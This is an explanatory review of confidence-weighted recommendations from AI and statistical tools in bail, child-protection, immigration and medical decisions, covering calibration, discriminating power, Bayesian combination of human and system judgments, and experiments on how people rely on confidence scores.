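# Confidence-weighted recommendations from AI systems and how well people use the weights

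## What a confidence-weighted recommendation is and how it reaches an official

A confidence-weighted recommendation is advice from an AI system or statistical tool that comes with some sign of how far to trust it, such as a percentage, a band like "high risk", a colour or a hedging phrase. Public agencies already use such advice. In many American courts, a judge deciding on bail gets a sheet of risk scores for the defendant. Child-protection workers in some counties see a number from 1 to 20 before they decide whether to investigate a report about a family. Immigration officers have software that gives a confidence score for a person's current address. The official still makes the decision, and the number is meant to help them judge when to follow the system.

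How well people use the weights matters more now that the best AI systems match skilled people on some tasks, because the gain then comes from knowing which of the two to believe in each case. In forecasting, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a gap of about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

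### Confidence and risk

A *confidence score* is the system's stated probability that its recommendation is right in a particular case, or a rating that stands for that probability. A vendor may advertise that a system is right 85% of the time, which is useful when buying it but of little help in judging an individual recommendation. Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, call the overall figure global uncertainty communication and the case-by-case figure local.

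A *risk score* is a number or band that indicates how likely an outcome is for a person or case, such as a defendant missing a court date or a child entering foster care. It may be a probability or only a rank.

A risk score that is a true probability converts directly into a confidence score for a yes-or-no prediction. Let *p* be the probability that the event happens. The system predicts "yes" when *p* is above 50% and "no" when it is below, and its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. If a defendant has a 3% risk of missing court, the system predicts with 97% confidence that the defendant will appear. Confidence is lowest at a risk of 50%, where either prediction is a coin toss. A middling risk score therefore means that the system cannot reliably predict the outcome, and people who read it as a moderately firm warning have misread it.

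The 50% floor holds only when there are two options. Markus and colleagues point out that when a system chooses among ten possible answers, an answer given 50% is the clear favourite, because the other nine share the remaining 50%.

The conversion also fails when an agency acts at a threshold other than 50%. A child-protection office might investigate every family whose risk of a removal exceeds 20%, because it considers a missed case much worse than a needless visit. The recommendation for a family at 25% is then "investigate", even though the system's estimate implies that the child will probably stay at home. That recommendation could be called 25% likely to be right, or simply right given the office's judgment about missed cases. The risk score doesn't determine which meaning of "right" to use, and anyone studying whether officials follow a system "when it deserves it" has to choose one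 first.

### Calibration and discriminating power

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. If the score is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the recommendations that carry 80% confidence are right. *Discriminating power* is how well the score separates the cases where the system is right from those where it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025) call this metacognitive sensitivity in *Beyond Accuracy*.

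Take three invented systems, each of which makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 700 of them right.

System A gives every recommendation a confidence of 70%, and 70% of them are correct. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for telling a good recommendation from a bad one because every recommendation gets the same score.

System B attaches 90% confidence to half of its 1,000 recommendations and 50% to the other half. It gets 450 of the first 500 right and 250 of the second 500. It is also calibrated, but a user can now tell which recommendations are more likely to be wrong, because 250 of the 300 errors are among those marked 50%.

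System C sorts the cases exactly as B does and gets the same ones right, but it gives confidences of 99% and 80% where B gives 90% and 50%. It is poorly calibrated but discriminates as well as B.

The usual measure of discriminating power is the area under the curve, or AUC. Li and Steyvers define it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If ties count as half, System A has an AUC of 0.5, the value for chance, while B and C both have about 0.74. For scores that vary smoothly, Li and Steyvers put confidence on a log-odds scale and model it as two bell curves of equal width, one for correct predictions and one for incorrect. If the peaks are *d* standard deviations apart, AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Peaks one standard deviation apart give an AUC of 0.76.

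Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. An engineer can use past cases to fit a curve that maps the stated scores to the observed frequencies, as Platt scaling does, and turn C into B. This doesn't help with A, because A gives every case the same score and would still do so after rescaling. According to Li and Steyvers, improving discrimination typically requires changing the model's design or training.

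Published AUC figures need some care because the abbreviation more commonly refers to a different measure. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives that tool an AUC of 0.739, which measures how well it ranks children who later entered foster care above children who did not. Li and Steyvers warn that this measure differs from the AUC for right and wrong predictions, and a good value for one does not guarantee a good value for the other.

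### From model output to screen

Officials rarely see the model's raw output. The system first rescales it, sorts it into bands or ranks, and applies a threshold that turns it into a recommended action. Most of these steps can't be reversed, so nobody can recover the raw output from the result.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool built with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures, is simple enough to calculate by hand. It assigns points to only nine factors from a defendant's file, which are age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) sets out the arithmetic as Dane County, Wisconsin, used it.

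For example, a 30-year-old might be arrested for a non-violent offence, with another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. On the scale for failure to appear, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2, for a total of 4. On the scale for new criminal activity, the same facts add 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 5. A fixed conversion turns each total into a score on a six-level scale, and here both scores are 4. (A third scale, for new violent crime, yields only a yes-or-no flag, which this defendant does not trigger.) A fixed matrix then combines the scores. It recommends a signature bond, which means release without a deposit, if both scores are below 5, and cash bail otherwise, so this defendant gets the signature bond. With a second missed date in the past two years, the failure-to-appear total would rise to 6 and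 the score to 5, and the recommendation would change to cash bail.

The conversion to six levels puts defendants with 9 and 13 points for new criminal activity in the same top level. The matrix discards more information, since a defendant one point over the line and another at the top of both scales get the same recommendation, "cash bail", with no indication that the first was a close call.

Local policy also sets the cut-off in the matrix. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the official guide to the tool, each local system should draw up its own matrix before using the scores, and Dane County's has changed since the version above. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the tool, reports that courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose together which recommendation goes with which scores, and that the matrix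 is coloured from green for the least restrictive recommendation to red for the most. Two counties can therefore give different advice about identical defendants even when they agree about the risk.

Judges can at least trace a recommendation back to its basis. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the printout or file they receive lists the recommendation, the scores, the nine inputs and the events in the criminal record behind them. It does not give a probability. A score of 4 is a level on a scale, and a judge who wants to know how many people at that level miss court has to find the figure in another source.

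Child-protection scores start with more information and lose more of it before they reach an official. In Douglas County, Colorado, a statistical model estimates the probability that a child will enter care within two years of a referral (a report to the agency). The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the family's history and rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1. The rescaling loses no information, because each sum has its own probability. The tool then loses information by sorting the probabilities into 20 groups of equal size, scored from 1 for the lowest-risk 5% to 20 for the highest-risk 5% (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*).

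A score of 20 is thus a rank and does not mean that a child is nearly certain to enter care. In Allegheny County, whose older tool uses the same scale, children with the top score enter care less than half of the time, as the ACLU notes. Ranks also don't show how much the probability changes between scores, so the step from 19 to 20 looks the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The probability differs widely between the ends of the scale. When the Douglas County team scored old referrals, 0.3% of the children who had a score of 1 and whose cases the county had investigated entered care within two years. Among children with a score of 20 whose referrals the county had turned away, 27% were referred again and then entered care.

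A rank also depends on a reference group, which the official may not know. Douglas County's cut-offs come from greater Denver, where families are on average at higher risk, so low scores are more common in the county than the "5% each" description suggests. Allegheny's scores in 2021 ranked children against referrals from 2010 to 2014. One easy remedy is to give officials the missing information. In a child-welfare trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, teams received a chart relating each score to the past rate of removals.

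A referral often includes several children, and the tools then keep only the highest score, a step that the bail scores do not need. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an example from the first version, which used one model to predict entry into care and another to predict a repeat referral. An older child scores 12 and 15 on the two models, a younger child scores 7 and 11, and the call screener sees 15. The screener cannot tell from that number which child it belongs to or which outcome it predicts. The highest score also loses its meaning as a rank. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 14% chance of at least one 20. They are not, so the true figure is lower, but the ACLU's audit confirms that taking the maximum shifts household scores upwards overall, and more so for Black households.

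The last step is to apply thresholds to the scores. Under the Allegheny policy that the ACLU describes, if anyone in the household scores 18 or more and at least one child on the referral is under 16, an investigation is the default unless a supervisor overrides it. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, the tool recommends no investigation. In all other cases it makes no recommendation. The ACLU gives a hypothetical report about a five-year-old who scores 5 and whose siblings, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18. The screener may see only the label "high risk", which is based entirely on the 15-year-old's score.

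Douglas County's trainers told staff that the score reflects only the family's history and nothing about the current allegation. Changing the score's format would not add information about the allegation. An official who treats a low score as a reason to doubt a credible new report is therefore misreading it.

### Ratings, lists and phrases

The address tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses comes closest to a confidence score in the plain sense. Its user guide shows example ratings of 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100, according to *USA* (Cox, 2026), an extract from reporting for the news site 404 Media. The ratings depend on where the address came from and how recent the data are. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found no public information on the tool's accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether 77 in 100 addresses with the lower rating are correct,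 even though the two decimal places suggest measurement. The rating also covers only whether a person lives at the address, not whether the agency has grounds to arrest them.

Medical systems can give much more information. A program that reads X-rays can list a probability for each disease it looks for, without sorting the probabilities into bands, applying a threshold or giving advice. Little of the model's output is lost this way, but the doctor has more work to do in interpreting it and deciding how to act. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists predictions from such a system in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

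A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may instead open its answer with "I'm not sure, but". That phrase is like a confidence band with no published limits. Even published bands can be ambiguous. In an example traffic-light display from Markus and colleagues, green covers scores above 0.70 and yellow covers 0.50 to 0.79, so 0.75 could be either. Researchers can extract numerical confidence estimates from a language model, for example from the probability it assigns to each successive fragment of text, or by sampling many answers to one question and measuring how much they agree. Li and Steyvers describe such methods as promising but the problem as still open. When they measured several language models on standard tests, the models' confidence varied widely in how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, and this did not simply track accuracy, so the same hedge from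 two models may deserve quite different weight.

### Reliance

*Reliance* is how often a person adopts the system's recommendation when it differs from their own. *Over-reliance* means adopting it more often than would give the best expected result, and *under-reliance* means adopting it less often. Both terms are defined by expected results, so someone who follows a well-calibrated 90% recommendation that turns out wrong has not over-relied.

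System B is right 90% of the time in one pile and 50% in the other. Suppose a caseworker working alone is right 70% of the time in both. If the caseworker adopts B's recommendations in the 90% pile and uses their own judgment in the other, the pair gets 450 + 350 = 800 cases right out of 1,000, while either alone would get 700. When a person and a system do better together than either does alone, this is called *complementary performance*. But Markus and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors in which combinations of humans and AI often did worse than the better of the two alone.

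If the caseworker adopts every recommendation, adopts none, or tosses a coin at each disagreement, they lose the extra 100 cases and the total returns to 700. Tossing a coin produces a moderate reliance rate but no benefit. A reliance rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether someone uses the weights well. To judge that, we need to know whether they rely on the system more when it is more likely to be right. System A's score never changes, so the caseworker stays at 700 under any of these policies unless they can tell which of their own judgments are likely to be wrong.

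An *override* is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Agencies can count overrides easily, but reliance is harder to observe because few officials write down what they would have decided without the system. Officials may agree with a recommendation without relying on it, so the override rate can give a misleading impression of reliance. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the Dane County bail trial, in which the judge overrode 24.5% of the recommendations shown. When the judge had not seen the recommendation, the decision still matched it in about 70% of cases.

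## How a rational official would use the weights

A rational official would combine the system's probability with their own opinion, then decide whether the result is high enough to act on. Few officials would do this as arithmetic, but the arithmetic gives the best result that the available information allows. Researchers can therefore use it as a standard to measure how far people fall short.

### Combining two probabilities

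Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% means odds of 0.25 and 60% means odds of 1.5. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. With two independent pieces of evidence:

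final odds = base-rate odds × ratio for the official's evidence × ratio for the system's evidence

Suppose 20% of the defendants in a court miss their hearings. A judge thinks one defendant has a 40% chance of missing a hearing, and the system estimates 60%. The judge's own evidence moved the odds from 0.25 to 0.67, a ratio of 2.67. The system's evidence moved them from 0.25 to 1.5, a ratio of 6. The final odds are 0.25 × 2.67 × 6 = 4, or a probability of 80%.

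The combined estimate is higher than 50%, the average of 40% and 60%, because both estimates are well above the base rate. Two separate reasons to worry about a defendant should worry the judge more than either one alone.

The 80% answer depends on the judge and the system having separate reasons. They might if the judge's 40% comes from something said at the hearing that the system has no record of, such as the defendant having just lost their home. If the judge instead reached 40% by reading the same criminal record that the system had already used in full, the judge's opinion adds nothing and the answer stays at 60%. The judge's and the system's estimates are the same in both cases, so the judge can't choose between 60% and 80% without knowing what went into the system's number. Douglas County's trainers therefore helped by telling staff that the score covers only the family's history.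 This means a screener's reading of a new allegation is mostly new evidence, whereas the score already reflects most of what they read in the family's file.

The formula also needs real probabilities, which a level on a scale or a rank from 1 to 20 does not supply.

### Deciding when to act

Let cFP be the cost of a false positive, such as detaining someone who would have come to court, and cFN the cost of a false negative, such as releasing someone who then doesn't appear. If the probability of the event is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × cFP, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × cFN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

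*p* > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

Agarwal and colleagues use the same rule in odds form, with cFP/cFN as the threshold, in their model of how radiologists decide.

A child-protection office that investigates when the estimated risk is above 20% is in effect treating a missed case as four times as bad as a needless visit. Detention is harsher, so a judge might set the threshold at 70%, which treats a needless detention as 2.33 times as bad as a missed hearing. This judge should detain the defendant at 80% and release them at 60%, so whether the defendant goes to jail depends on whether the system had already used the judge's information.

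Overrides are harder to interpret when the decision also depends on how bad each outcome would be. A judge who fully accepts the system's 60% estimate may still reject its recommendation because they think detention does more harm than the people who wrote the local policy thought it did. That is a disagreement about values, and a more accurate score would not resolve it.

### Two mistakes that can cancel out

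Agarwal and colleagues study two errors in combining the evidence. *Automation neglect* means giving the system's information less weight than one's own. In the formula, giving it half weight means taking the square root of the system's likelihood ratio. They call overweighting the system "automation bias", though that term usually means following a machine despite available evidence against it. *Signal dependence neglect* means treating the system's assessment and one's own as separate evidence when both rest partly on the same facts.

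In the earlier example, the judge got to 40% from the criminal record, and the right answer is 60%. If the judge wrongly assumes independence, they reach 80% and detain someone they should have released. If they also mistakenly give the system's evidence half weight, its ratio of 6 shrinks to 2.45, the final odds are 0.67 × 2.45 = 1.63, and the probability is 62%. The two errors nearly cancel, so the judge is only two points off and makes the right decision.

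The two mistakes nearly cancel only by luck. Had the system's estimate been 90%, the same habits would have taken the judge to 80%, ten points too low. If the judge's information had been independent, half weight would have left them at 62% when the right answer was 80%, and they would have released someone who was above their own threshold for detention. A sensible-looking decision is therefore weak evidence that someone has combined the information properly. Correcting only one mistake can also make things worse. If a trainer persuades this judge to give the system full weight but doesn't mention the overlap, the judge goes from 62% to 80% and starts detaining people who should be released.

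According to Agarwal and colleagues, only one of the two mistakes, signal dependence neglect, can by itself make the system's advice harmful. Their estimates suggest that radiologists make both. Someone who underweights good evidence moves towards the right answer but stops short of it. If they cross the threshold, the right answer lies beyond it too, so they were right to change their decision. Someone who counts the same facts twice can overshoot, like the judge who went from 40% to 80% and would have made the right decision without the system.

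### How much the system adds

An accurate AI system may be of little use to an official who already has its information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Taken alone, a flag from either raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. Two flags raise it to 83.1% if the evidence is independent, so a system that looks useless alone can be valuable as a second opinion. If the AI mostly summarises an X-ray that the doctor has already read, the second flag adds very little.

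Amin and colleagues also analyze what happens when people always treat the system's evidence as independent. In their model, the person and the system each hold some clues from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. Seeing the system's estimate always helps if the overlap is below one half, but above that, a weak system makes the person's estimates worse, because counting the shared clues twice hurts accuracy more than the new clues improve it.

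For example, suppose the overlap is two thirds and the official's own clues are as informative as their background knowledge. The system then helps only if its precision (the inverse of the variance of its errors) is at least two thirds of the official's. Once its precision passes about 1.1 times the official's, the agency would do better using the system's estimate alone. If the overlap is above three quarters, the official with the system never does better than both the official alone and the system alone. An ideal official would benefit from the system in all of these cases, so double counting causes all of the damage.

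These thresholds come from a model that assumes bell-shaped errors and a person who never learns about the overlap, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for a real agency. They do suggest that high overlap is a concern, and the overlap could be high if an agency builds a tool from its own records and gives it to staff who have just read those records.

Some experimental evidence suggests that new information matters as well as accuracy. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI systems. Both systems had an average error of about 14%, but one used two features of each house that participants saw only under meaningless labels, so its estimates contained information they could hardly use themselves. That system reduced participants'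 average error by 6.24 percentage points and the other by 5.96, a small difference with overlapping margins of error. When the screen highlighted the features that supplied new information, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points, so people may need to see where the system's evidence differs from theirs to benefit much from it.

The same paper measures how much useful information ends up in people's decisions. In data from an earlier study of deepfakes, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information available for telling fake videos from genuine ones. People's decisions contained about 15% before they saw the AI's predictions and only 30% afterward, less than half of what they would have achieved by copying the AI.

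### The trouble with grading by outcome

Many experiments use a simpler standard, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe as following the system's recommendations if and only if they are correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies this standard to cases where the person and the system start with different answers, and counts switching from a right answer to a wrong one as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, also defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice.

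An experimenter who has the answers can easily apply this standard afterwards, but the person deciding doesn't have them and may be marked down for a good decision. Suppose that an official and a system disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, that the system is right in 80 of them, and that nothing distinguishes those 80 from the rest. The official's best policy is to follow the system every time and get 80 right. Graded by outcome, the official has over-relied 20 times and never under-relied, which suggests that they should trust the system less. If they respond by overriding it in ten cases at random, then on average their over-reliance falls to 18 cases, but their correct decisions also fall, to 74.

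*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contradiction in published research. In several experiments, people with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which implies that they should have followed it more. But when the researchers graded by outcome, they traced most of the lost performance to people accepting wrong advice and concluded that people followed the AI too much. Outcome grading also treats all errors alike, whether the AI was slightly or far more likely than the person to be right.

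Hindsight is fairer when we use it to look for a pattern over many cases. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) proposes such a test, in which a person's view should prevail over an AI's more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. An official who passes has some ability to spot the system's mistakes, but may still reject more good advice than bad. In the example with 100 disagreements, the system is right in 80 and wrong in 20. An official who overrode 30% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones would pass the test, but would correct 6 decisions and spoil 16. Because the system is right four times as often as it is wrong in these disagreements, overrides improve the overall results only if the official rejects wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate at which they reject right ones.

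Schoeffer and colleagues keep the ideal of following only correct advice, but they distinguish how often people follow the system from how well they choose when to follow it. In one of their examples, the system gets seven of ten recommendations right and the person accepts seven. Acceptance here includes recommendations the person would have agreed with anyway. All ten decisions are correct if the person accepts exactly the seven correct recommendations, but only four are correct if they reject three good recommendations and accept all three bad ones.

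### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues measure this distinction without requiring people to know the answers. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the details of the case, the person's initial answer and the system's answer, and must pick one of the two answers. They call the rate of reliance the *reliance level*. The *rational baseline* is the score from the better of two fixed policies, always using the system's answer or always using the person's. The *rational benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's average score when choosing case by case. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the person's and the system's answers can add.

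System B is right in 90% of cases in one pile of 500 and 50% in the other, while its caseworker is right in 70% of both. The baseline is therefore 700 correct decisions, and the benchmark is 800. If the system and the caseworker make their errors independently within each pile, they disagree on 170 cases in the 90% pile and 250 in the 50% pile. The ideal decision-maker sides with the system in the 170 and with the caseworker in the 250. Siding with the system in 170 of these 420 disagreements is a reliance level of about 40%.

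The coin-tossing caseworker, who gets 700 cases right, has a reliance level of 50%. They over-rely, but that lowers their score only slightly. Guo and colleagues' method measures the effect by calculating what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the system equally often. With 210 recommendations to accept, the ideal decision-maker would take all 170 from the 90% pile and 40 from the other, and get 784 right. The caseworker therefore loses 16 cases by following the system too often (the *reliance loss*) and the other 84 by following it in the wrong cases (the *discrimination loss*). A manager who noticed only the over-reliance could get the caseworker's rate down to exactly 40%, but if the caseworker still chose at random, the total would stay at 700.

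Guo and colleagues then reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, Lai and Tan had asked people to detect fake hotel reviews with various kinds of AI help. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' opinions, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. Telling people how accurate the AI was led to a similar reliance loss to showing them a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, but a smaller discrimination loss.

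In an experiment by Bansal and co-authors, people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either partner alone. Explanations brought no clear further benefit, and the original team suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI too often, but nearly all of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions rather than from how often they followed it. The pairs also achieved only a small part of the possible gain, which the original study could not show because it compared them only with each partner alone.

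The third experiment most resembles a court's work. Fogliato and co-authors had people predict whether defendants would be arrested again, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who saw the AI's estimate from the start and those who first made their own prediction. Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought the rate at which people followed the AI closer to the right one, without helping them choose the right cases in which to follow it.

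These results depend on how one estimates the benchmark. When every case is unique, one can't use repeat cases to learn how often each partner is right. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the observed data as the whole truth, which can credit the ideal decision-maker with knowing answers that are available only in hindsight. This could inflate the discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions held with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

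The framework has other limits. It covers a choice between two answers, so it does not fit a judge who sets a bail amount somewhere between the system's figure and their own. A large discrimination loss also can't be used to tell whether people misjudged the system or themselves. Few agencies could calculate this loss, because they rarely record officials' unaided opinions and can't observe some outcomes, such as whether a detained defendant would have come to court.

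### When a less accurate system helps more

People can only pick out a system's likely mistakes if something marks them, and the confidence score is the obvious marker. Li and Steyvers start from a simple rule that people should follow the system when it is more likely to be right than they are. The system's likelihood of being right is how often it is actually right at the confidence level it reports, not the stated figure.

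Under this rule, a less accurate system can be more helpful. If a system's confidence is always high when it is right and low when it is wrong, the person knows to ignore its errors. If the system is right in a share θ of cases, and the person is right in a share *c* of the rest, together they get θ + (1 − θ)*c* right. Someone who is right 55% of the time can therefore reach 66% with a system that is only 25% accurate. A system that is right 66% of the time but gives every answer the same confidence also brings the total to 66%, since the person can do no better than always follow it.

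The advantage depends on the person having something to contribute. If *c* is close to zero, the total is roughly θ, so the more accurate system is better. In Li and Steyvers's full model, too, a person who can only guess should always follow the system, so how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones makes no difference.

For imperfect scores, and a person with the same confidence *c* in every case, their formula for the best achievable accuracy is

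*c*[θΦ(*r*) + (1 − θ)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + θ[1 − Φ(*r*)], where *r* = [logit(*c*) − logit(θ)]/*d* − *d*/2

Here logit is the logarithm of the odds, and Φ and *d* have the same meanings as in the formula for the AUC, so *d* is larger when the score better separates right answers from wrong ones. The part multiplied by *c* covers the cases people decide for themselves, and the last part covers the correct recommendations they follow.

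To test the idea, Li and Steyvers recruited 110 people online, showed each person 100 three-second animations of coloured dots, and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. They learned the correct answer after every trial. Each person worked with one of five assistants, and the experimenters set each assistant's accuracy and discriminating power. Without advice, participants were right 55% of the time on average, and the "best expected" column below comes from applying the formula to that figure.

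| Assistant's accuracy | Discriminating power (AUC) | Best expected accuracy with advice | Participants' accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

Participants came close to the best expected accuracy with all five assistants. They could exceed it slightly, because the formula doesn't account for people being surer of some of their own answers than others. The 55% assistant helped significantly more than any of the three 66% assistants with an AUC of 0.89 or less. An agency that chooses between two tools on accuracy alone could therefore buy the one that helps its staff less.

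The participants had advantages that officials lack. Most importantly, they saw the correct answer immediately after every decision, so they could learn how reliable the assistant's confidence was. A court may wait months to find out whether a defendant appears. A theoretical result in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) suggests that people learn from such feedback more efficiently when the system's confidence is perfectly aligned with their own.

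The formula also assumes that people do as well on the cases where the system is unsure as on any others, but real cases are often hard for everyone. If a thin file leaves the system at 50%, the caseworker reading it may be close to guessing too, so leaving the decision to the caseworker may not improve it, even if the score is accurate. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if the person and the system err on the same cases often enough, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. Their formula for this limit is approximate, and it leaves out discussion that leads to a new answer. A caseworker who phones the child's school after seeing an uncertain score can still improve on both the system's answer and their own first one.

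## Experiments in which people see a confidence score

Experiments with confidence scores test whether people follow a system more when its score is high, and whether they make better decisions as a result. People usually do follow the system more. Whether their decisions improve depends on how good the score is and how much information people have that the system lacks.

### Following the score and deciding better

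Some of the early work comes from aviation, where ice on an aircraft can cause a stall. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing, some with a decision aid and some without. The aid helped pilots handle the ice when its information was accurate, but when the information was inaccurate they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if the display gave commands.

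McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a confidence display would help pilots tell good advice from bad. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half also saw its current confidence as they flew. The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

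These pilots still used the display crudely. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. With two options, someone who always rejects advice that is right 60% of the time will be right only 40% of the time.

In a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, participants trusted recommendations more when the system's confidence was above 80% and were more sceptical when it was below 60% (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026, *Too Sure for Our Own Good*). But better-judged trust was not enough to improve the joint decisions. According to the summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), this is because the result also depends on whether the person knows enough to make up for the system's errors.

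Both findings can hold if the person and the system tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The caseworker who gained 100 correct decisions by following System B only in its 90% pile was equally accurate in both piles of 500. Suppose instead that the caseworker is right 85% of the time in the 90% pile and 55% in the other. They still get 700 right alone, and the same policy is still the best one, but it now yields 450 + 275 = 725. The caseworker gains only a quarter as much, despite using the score perfectly, because they now rely on their own judgment only in the cases where it is weakest.

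Tatasciore and her co-authors found the same pattern with perfectly calibrated labels. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these labels meant the advice was right 90% and 60% of the time. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones. This gives an AUC of 0.70, so the labels were also somewhat useful for telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

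Students were more willing to accept advice labelled highly confident than advice labelled somewhat confident, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was right, they accepted it 91% of the time if it was labelled highly confident and 87% if it was labelled somewhat confident. When it was wrong, they rejected it 64% of the time if it was labelled highly confident and 74% if it was labelled somewhat confident. Their overall accuracy works out at about 85%, against 84% for the students who saw no labels, and Tatasciore and colleagues found no significant effect of the labels on any measure of accuracy.

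The students had little to gain in this task. In unaided practice they had been right 82% to 84% of the time, more often than the adviser, and they could check its advice against the information on the screen. Accepting every highly confident recommendation and changing nothing else would have raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite two earlier studies by Bartlett and McCarley, in which people judged whether blue or orange dots were more common and did no better when the aid displayed how certain it was.

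Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, did find an improvement. They asked 272 people to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 from facts such as age, education and working hours. After ten practice cases, everyone judged 40 more. All but a control group had help from a model that was right in 80% of those 40 cases. The control group was right 78.0% of the time. People who saw only the model's prediction scored 79.0%, and people who also knew its overall accuracy scored 79.6%. Those who saw its confidence in each case scored 82.5%, significantly better than the control group. That score is also slightly better than the model's, but the groups were small and the paper does not test that difference.

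The researchers had picked the cases so that the model was overconfident in half of its eight errors and suitably unsure in the other half. This allowed them to see what the score did to people's agreement with each kind of advice. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw the confidence score had:

- about 2.1 times the odds of agreeing with a correct prediction;
- about 0.6 times the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction when the model was suitably unsure;
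- about 2.8 times the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction when the model was overconfident.

The two effects on wrong predictions roughly cancelled out, so the improvement came mainly from people accepting more of the correct predictions. A model with a larger share of confident errors could have eliminated the gain. These figures measure agreement rather than reliance, because participants didn't record an answer before they saw the model's.

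Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were also about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the system's certainty was high.

But high confidence does not always persuade people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI help, and the system's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people read true and false statements alongside an AI's verdict on each, given at one of five confidence levels. As its title indicates, people wrongly rejected confident verdicts that someone was lying. A fraud flag is also an accusation, so officials may resist one even when its confidence score is high.

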